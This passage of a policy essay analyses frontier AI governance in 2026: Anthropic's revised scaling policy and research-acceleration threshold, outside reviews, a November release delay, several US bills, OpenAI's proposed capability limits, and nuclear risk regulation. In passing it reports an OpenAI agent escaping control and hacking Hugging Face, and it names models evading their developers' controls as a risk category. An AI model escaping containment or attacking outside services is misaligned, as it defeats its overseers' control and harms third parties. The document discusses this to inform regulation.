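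California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic could break its scaling policy without necessarily breaking that law. The company handles its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state attorney general would probably have to enforce that framework rather than the scaling policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and both frameworks have provisions about competitors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without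 comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels" to decide when to apply stronger security and deployment measures, and warned that it might not adopt these measures unless others did the same. As written, OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after a competitor has released a dangerous system.

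### Published judgement and its reviewers

Version 3 replaces some of the lost triggers with public goals, which Anthropic sets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and public grades of its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and announced in October that it had succeeded. A public goal with a deadline can evidently produce real work. But no release depended on meeting this goal, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had done so.

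Outside reviewers provide a more independent check on the Risk Reports. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the original idea of scaling policies. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The policy does not require Anthropic to change anything after such a finding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

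The terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR had much more access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less. The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR on the evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

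Anthropic has a lot of influence over when a full outside review becomes compulsory, because it decides whether a model is "highly capable", and its officers, board or trust decide whether a report's redactions are significant. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a full outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not demand one for the August report, and criticises the company for leaving cyberattacks out of the main risks it assesses.

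### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The new policy had its first serious test in autumn 2026. Its threshold for automated research is meant to catch AI that improves AI so fast that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the rate of progress, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

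Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is 9-fold, and doubling the rate makes it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The July revision clarified that AI must raise the overall pace, so offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold.

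In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

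No measurement could settle a difference that small. METR later estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On the same 9-fold baseline, that range implies a 17-fold to 729-fold improvement in a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

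Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, it wrote in documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

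Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them, and a company that waited for a clear trend would act late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the material METR could not publish included Anthropic's predictions for future models. Zinner notes that the company has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

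### What changed when Anthropic met the threshold

Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. It required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, and a documented case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned AI to acceptable levels. Version 3.4 includes that level of security in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results with outside review.

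These are substantial tasks, and some had begun before November. None requires the company to slow down. The commitments to delay might apply if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, but only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds. By mid-November, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

The lighter consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had met the threshold. Koessler and colleagues worried that fixed limits would reward low estimates, but Anthropic declared a crossing that outsiders could not have proved. It would have had a much stronger reason to keep its estimate at 1.97 if reaching 2 had meant halting its research. Anthropic may also have disclosed the crossing because a company can face legal action for hiding an important risk from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement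 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time.

Faster progress also makes published judgement less timely. If AI improves twice as fast, a six-month gap between Risk Reports covers as much progress as a year did before. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has already analysed.

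### The November delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company will use the extra time to strengthen protections, and that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The company had also limited employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring and controls.

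Amodei's stated reason was that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require", although the timing suggests a link with the research threshold. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei does not mention a threshold in the scaling policy or either of the conditions about competitors. The concerns included hacking, and version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

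On the public evidence, executive judgement caused the delay, though the policy may have played some part. Anthropic has committed to keeping its chemical and biological safeguards at least as strong as before, and weak classifiers on a more capable model could have put that commitment at risk. But Amodei described a higher standard for more capable models, not a failure to meet the existing one.

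The six-week delay counts against the view that a company without a binding trigger will never hold back a model. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A delay that long is a real disadvantage in such a competitive market, and Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission before.

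Still, outsiders cannot tell how good the classifiers have to be before the delay ends. Under the 2023 policy, they could have asked whether expert testers had found a risk of catastrophe. Now the same executives who chose to delay can decide that the classifiers are good enough, and a competitor's release in December might make them more likely to.

### What a law could change

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is good evidence that a trigger can work if the company defines the safeguards in advance and has the means to implement them. It is weaker evidence about how other companies would respond to a legal requirement, because Anthropic chose to write a strict policy and so was probably more willing than most to comply.

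Anthropic's retreat is also a poor guide to how a law would perform. Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A statute that bound every major developer would remove much of this problem. Anthropic itself says the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now calls for legislation that includes limits on the speed of development. The next section discusses this proposal.

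However, a US law could not easily control what foreign companies train at home, though it could restrict what they sell in the United States. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American developer could still argue for weaker rules by pointing to China, even if all its domestic competitors had to follow the same rules.

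A statute would not solve the other problems that led to version 3 either. Regulators would find a biology test just as ambiguous as Anthropic did. A law requiring security that is currently impossible would amount to a ban until governments helped provide that security. Legislators might want such a ban, but they should choose it openly rather than discover it when a model reaches the threshold.

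A law would also be harder to correct. If legislators had copied the 2023 policy, any model that passed half of the self-replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, a requirement Anthropic considered unnecessary a year later. The company revised its research threshold twice between April and July 2026 because it was hard to define. Some of these changes were probably improvements, so a law would need a way to allow similar ones. A regulator could approve them after hearing from developers, which would keep a company from rewriting a threshold just as its model approached it.

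## US proposals of late 2026: court orders, capability limits and caps on development

Anthropic's policy lets its executives decide when to hold back a model. Several US proposals from the second half of 2026, none of which is in force, would give part of that decision to a court, a government official or AI companies acting by agreement.

| Proposal | First screen | What brings a restriction | Who must make the case | Status in early December 2026 |
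| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | The government, in court | Leaked draft, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then revenue and spending | An official's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing the Secretary holds | Introduced in the House |
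| OpenAI's capability limits | Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Reaching an agreed limit | The developer, who must show adequate safeguards | Proposal to other companies |
| California's SB 27 | Research spending and training compute | Nothing further, since the limits always apply | Nobody | Introduced in the state Senate |

### Anthropic's draft: proving that a disaster is imminent

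In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit what the government can do.

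Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt the model.

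The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, and imminence would probably be the hardest part to prove. Alder's estimated risk of 1 in 5,000 per year is about 1 in 20,000 over any three months. A judge could accept this estimate and still conclude that no attack was imminent.

A safeguard can be worth requiring long before a disaster is imminent. In the earlier example, a $70 million safeguard was worth its cost once the yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster reached 0.1%. If a judge took "imminent" to mean at least a 10% chance within a year, the government could not act until the risk reached 100 times that level. Under the draft, the government might be able to stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe, but it could not require a cheap filter on a model like Alder.

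Safety advocates had a more basic complaint, that the draft is too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The draft could have that effect if its new, narrow power replaced broader ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency that could stop a model under the draft.

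Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. After the backlash, it said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The rewrite would not make it any easier to prove an imminent risk.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. An official who can halt any model could use safety as a pretext to punish a company, and American courts can issue temporary orders within days when they need to. But Congress could set a less demanding test, letting a court order a specific safeguard on proof of a material risk and requiring proof of imminent harm only for a complete ban.

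David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft as too broad. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

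Sacks has a point about the threshold, since a training run of that size cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices. Under such a strict test, the government could rarely block a start-up's model, but the start-up might still have to pay for regular evaluations. Anthropic could answer both sets of critics by proposing to cover fewer developers and give the government more power over them. The FRONTIER Act does this to some extent.

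### The FRONTIER Act: three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill starts from the same compute threshold as SB 53 and then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

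| Tier | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
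| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment, with reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review these thresholds every two years but could only raise them. That would work if 10<sup>26</sup> operations became cheap and the resulting models proved harmless. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

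The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agent's escape and the hacking of Hugging Face. After that incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

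### How far the FRONTIER Act could require safeguards

Developers would still write their own frameworks and choose their own risk thresholds. But the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements, including for how developers identify these thresholds and decide whether to release a model. Federal officials could therefore probably reject a framework that would permit almost anything. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per day.

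A licensed organisation must also assess whether the very large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both. Of the four proposals, this bill comes closest to making a risk estimate the legal test.

But comparing total benefits with total risk is a weak way to choose safeguards. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, so it would easily pass this test without any safeguards. Yet a $70 million safeguard that removed 70% of the risk would prevent an average of $700 million in losses a year. A better test would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, as in the British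 rule of "as low as reasonably practicable".

If the licensed organisation finds a deficiency, it recommends corrective action. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly oblige the developer to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules might create that obligation, because they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

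The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a reason to be strict and some protection against pressure from the developer that pays it. It might also encourage the organisation to make long lists of recommendations, since an unnecessary one would do it little harm.

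Some dangerous models would not receive this assessment. The developer of Birch, Alder's more powerful successor, only recently reached $2 billion in yearly revenue, so it might count as large but not very large. In that case, an auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but no licensed organisation would judge whether Birch's safeguards were adequate.

### Emergency orders

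The FRONTIER Act's strongest power applies to every frontier developer. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, and may make the order depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could allow Birch's developer to offer detailed biology help only to vetted customers, which would in effect require a specific safeguard.

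Imminence may be easier to prove under this bill than under Anthropic's draft. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be years away, so Birch might meet the test on the day of its release. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so Congress should say which meaning it intends.

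The procedure lets the Secretary act first and prove the case later:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem if there is time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
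4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides whether it does. The developer cannot go to court until there is a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The court can then overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This leaves the developer with the harder task, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge before halting anything.

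Acting first is valuable if a model is about to cause harm, but mistakes would be expensive. If Birch brought in half of its developer's $2 billion yearly revenue, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost about $123 million in sales. The time limits reduce this cost. The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk has passed, and could reduce the cost further by restricting only the dangerous uses.

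A risk finding triggers one automatic step. If a licensed organisation concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an order but does not have to. A Secretary who wanted American companies to release models quickly could decline to act on an alarming referral.

Like Anthropic's draft, the bill could take options away from the government. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but it would give one cabinet member a great deal of responsibility.

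Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models to protect the public without undermining innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a mixed view of the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

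Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. By mid-September, the full House had not voted on any of the AI bills that its committees had approved over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill has not become law when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

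### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

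The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, and its perplexity is low if it tends to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might score 3. Companies could agree not to go below 3.5 until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

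This would be a capability threshold with the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence about safeguards was inconclusive, the developer would have to wait, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could go ahead. Perplexity is also much easier to measure than the chance of a terrorist attack. But someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, which involves most of the same difficulties as estimating risk.

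Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

A model's perplexity depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose a model scores a perplexity of 8 on a text divided into 100 tokens. If a similar model divided the text into 125 shorter tokens and gave the whole text the same probability, its perplexity would be 8<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 5.3. A developer close to the limit could therefore use longer tokens to make its model look weaker. A regulator could prevent this by measuring the result per character, but the developer could still get the same effect by training the model less on the kind of text used in the test.

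Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, much as a limit on pretraining compute would. Companies might then reach the same dangerous abilities by a different route, and the agreed measure would give less warning.

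Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of dangerous abilities, because a sudden fall in it would be a good reason to run those tests early. Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity as the only condition for slowing down.

### SB 27: limits that apply without a risk estimate

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would restrict the largest developers even if nobody had found their models dangerous. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) says the bill targets the five fastest-moving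 companies.

From April 2027, these developers would face two limits. They could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. They would also have to wait a set period after last training a model before using it to automate that research. During this period, they could still test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety work. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank.

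A cap on the percentage of compute used for research would cause a one-time slowdown, but growth in total compute could soon offset it. Suppose a company devotes 60% of its compute to research and the cap is 40%. Its research compute falls by a third. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old level after about seven months and then grows as fast as before. A company could also increase its research allowance by serving more customers. The state would have to keep lowering the cap to keep slowing research.

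Unlike the cap, the delay has a larger effect when AI progresses faster. Under a three-month delay, a company would do research with models at least three months old. If AI progressed at twice its former speed, those models would be behind by what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the former speed, the gap would be two and a half years. Lifland and colleagues therefore see the cap as a way to slow progress immediately and the delay as protection against a runaway acceleration after AI has taken over most research.

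### Who could change the limits

The legislature would set the initial limits. From July 2027, California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. The office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News. Mowshowitz adds that the state could set an absolute limit on model capabilities.

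These decisions would probably rest mainly on monthly reports that developers would have to publish on their models' abilities, how they divide their compute, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. An office could use the reports to tighten the limits when research was accelerating, without estimating the chance that any one model would cause a disaster.

SB 27 uses only a spending and compute test to impose some of the heaviest duties of any proposal. Heim and Koessler advise the opposite, attaching only light duties to crossing a compute threshold. A company with excellent safeguards faces the same cap as a careless one, so the cap gives neither a direct reason to improve.

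There is still a good argument for the bill. It addresses the danger of a runaway acceleration of AI research, which a risk estimate for a single model would barely capture. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed its own research threshold, which shows how hard it would be to get a clear measurement before acting. A limit that applies from the start avoids that problem, though the state would still need some measure of progress to decide when to change the limit.

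### Loopholes and support

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they also give the most detailed account of its weaknesses. Their main worry is the exemption for models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold may be better than an older, larger model that a company has had to wait several months to use. Companies could then do their research with small models and barely slow down.

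A developer could also let start-ups do AI research with its newest models, then benefit from what they learned. Because each developer could choose how to count its compute, it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. These authors themselves forecast that AI would probably have overtaken human AI researchers by then.

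The bill has stronger financial penalties than SB 53. For each violation, a court could impose a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of the developer's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, though the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might, quite optimistically, gain about a year for safety research and wider agreements, but they fear that April 2027 may already be too late.

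Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though a year earlier his concerns about poor implementation would have stopped him from doing so. Some employees of the companies it would restrict also like it, including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who supports it based on early accounts. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, has mixed feelings because of the percentage cap. These are personal views and don't commit OpenAI to supporting the bill.

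Anthropic's Dario Amodei has moved in a similar direction since the company's draft leaked. In November, he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and control of the overall pace of frontier development.

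### AB 1, and what Congress might override

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a companion bill, AB 1, on the same day as SB 27. It would keep but tighten SB 53's system of published frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, it would lower the compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, put outside evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It also has a section on emergency shutdowns and would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

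Alder, which SB 53 does not cover, would be above the new threshold. Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft would also apply to AB 1, unless that bill's other tests excluded smaller companies. The objection applies less to SB 27 because few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research.

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, California's legislators will start work in earnest on both bills on 4 January 2027. The attorney general's support should help, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author of AB 1. But SB 27's April deadline leaves less than three months, and a California bill normally needs a two-thirds vote to take effect that soon.

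Congress could also override state limits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft of a broader federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the bill, but it could prevent California from enforcing SB 27's limits.

The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. A limit on research compute does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so the ban might not block SB 27's cap. It probably would block the monthly reports and independent checks that California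 needs to enforce the cap.

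## Nuclear safety: numerical risk limits that inform judgement

Most AI safety laws are too new to show how a regulator uses risk estimates over many years, but nuclear regulators have decades of experience with them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both compare risk estimates with numerical limits, but they rarely let the comparison alone settle a decision. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, while bank regulators do nearly the opposite.

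### The US safety goals

In 1986, the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first goal limits the added risk to 1 in 2 million a year. According to the NRC, the policy statement that set these goals "was not a regulation", though it influenced later regulatory decisions.

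Deaths outside a plant are hard to estimate, so the NRC mostly uses two substitutes. One is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor's fuel, which should be below 10<sup>−4</sup> (1 in 10,000) per reactor. The other is the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety, which should be below 10<sup>−5</sup>. This resembles the indirect use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

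Operators estimate these frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways an accident could start, work out which safety systems would have to fail, and combine the probabilities.

Vietti-Cook (1999), in *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation*, sets out the Commission's view of how to use the results of risk assessments. A decision is "risk-based" if it rests solely on the numerical results, and "risk-informed" if it also takes into account other factors, such as engineering judgement and operating experience. The Commission does not endorse risk-based decisions, because a reactor's risk assessment may be incomplete, but it accepts probability calculations as proof that an operator meets certain criteria, such as limits on radiation doses.

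The core damage goal is therefore an advisory threshold, but it supplements many compulsory rules, most of which the NRC developed without numerical risk estimates. These require safety systems that can cope with a set list of accidents, and a low risk estimate does not by itself exempt a plant from the rules.

### A plant asks to test a pump less often

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies to operators that want to change the terms on which the NRC licensed their plant.

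Suppose an operator wants to test an emergency pump less often. The plant needs this pump about once in 100 years. If the pump fails, a second system has a 1 in 50 chance of failing too, which would damage the core. Less testing would raise the pump's chance of failure from 1% to 3%, an increase of two percentage points. The rise in core damage frequency is:

1/100 × 2/100 × 1/50 = 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year

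The guide then places the change in one of three regions.

| Rise in yearly core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10<sup>−6</sup> | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably certain to be below 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Above 10<sup>−5</sup> | Does not normally consider it |

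This request falls in the middle region. If the plant's total is 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, the NRC will consider the request. The operator must also pass a similar test for large early releases, with every threshold ten times lower. The NRC examines a result more closely the nearer it is to a boundary.

A change that passes both tests must also comply with existing rules, unless the operator seeks an exemption, and preserve safety margins and "defence in depth" (several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another). The operator must also monitor its effects. If the pump and the second system share a power supply, one fault could disable both. The simple multiplication would then understate the risk, and the NRC could refuse the request.

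The boundaries are "intentionally blurry". An operator whose estimate was slightly above 10<sup>−5</sup> could argue that it had made cautious assumptions or that the change had benefits the model left out. The operator has to justify its methods and show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not change the outcome. It must also compare the mean estimate with the guideline, so it cannot use a lower median instead.

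The limits become firm when the NRC does not review the decision. Operators can approve some changes themselves, but if the estimated risk exceeds the guidelines, they can only ask the NRC to review the change. AI laws could likewise make the same threshold advisory for an independent regulator and binding on a company that approves its own releases.

### Britain's two lines

Britain uses two thresholds to divide risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 10<sup>−4</sup> is normally unacceptable, and one below 10<sup>−6</sup> is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The American core damage goal is also 10<sup>−4</sup>, but it applies to the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core, which most people would survive.

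*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains what operators of sites with major accident hazards must do in each risk band. Above the upper line, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. This is close to an automatic trigger, although the operator can choose the measures. In the middle band, the operator must make a case specific to its site, with more detail for higher risks. Below the lower line, following current codes and good practice may be enough.

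The middle band depends most on judgement, because an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the regulator has no formula for "gross" and decides case by case. For high risks, it starts from the position that an operator should adopt a measure costing up to ten times its benefit.

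In the earlier AI example, a $70 million safeguard broke even when the yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster reached 0.1%. With a factor of ten, a developer would have to adopt it once the risk reached 0.01%. The factor adds a safety margin, and the trigger is still lower for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

Britain's limits on individual risk would work badly for AI. The hypothetical model Alder had a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of contributing to an attack that killed a thousand people. Spread over 340 million Americans, that adds only about 1 in 1.7 billion to each person's yearly risk of death, far below the "broadly acceptable" line. ONR deals with this by setting separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 people or more. An AI law would need similar targets.

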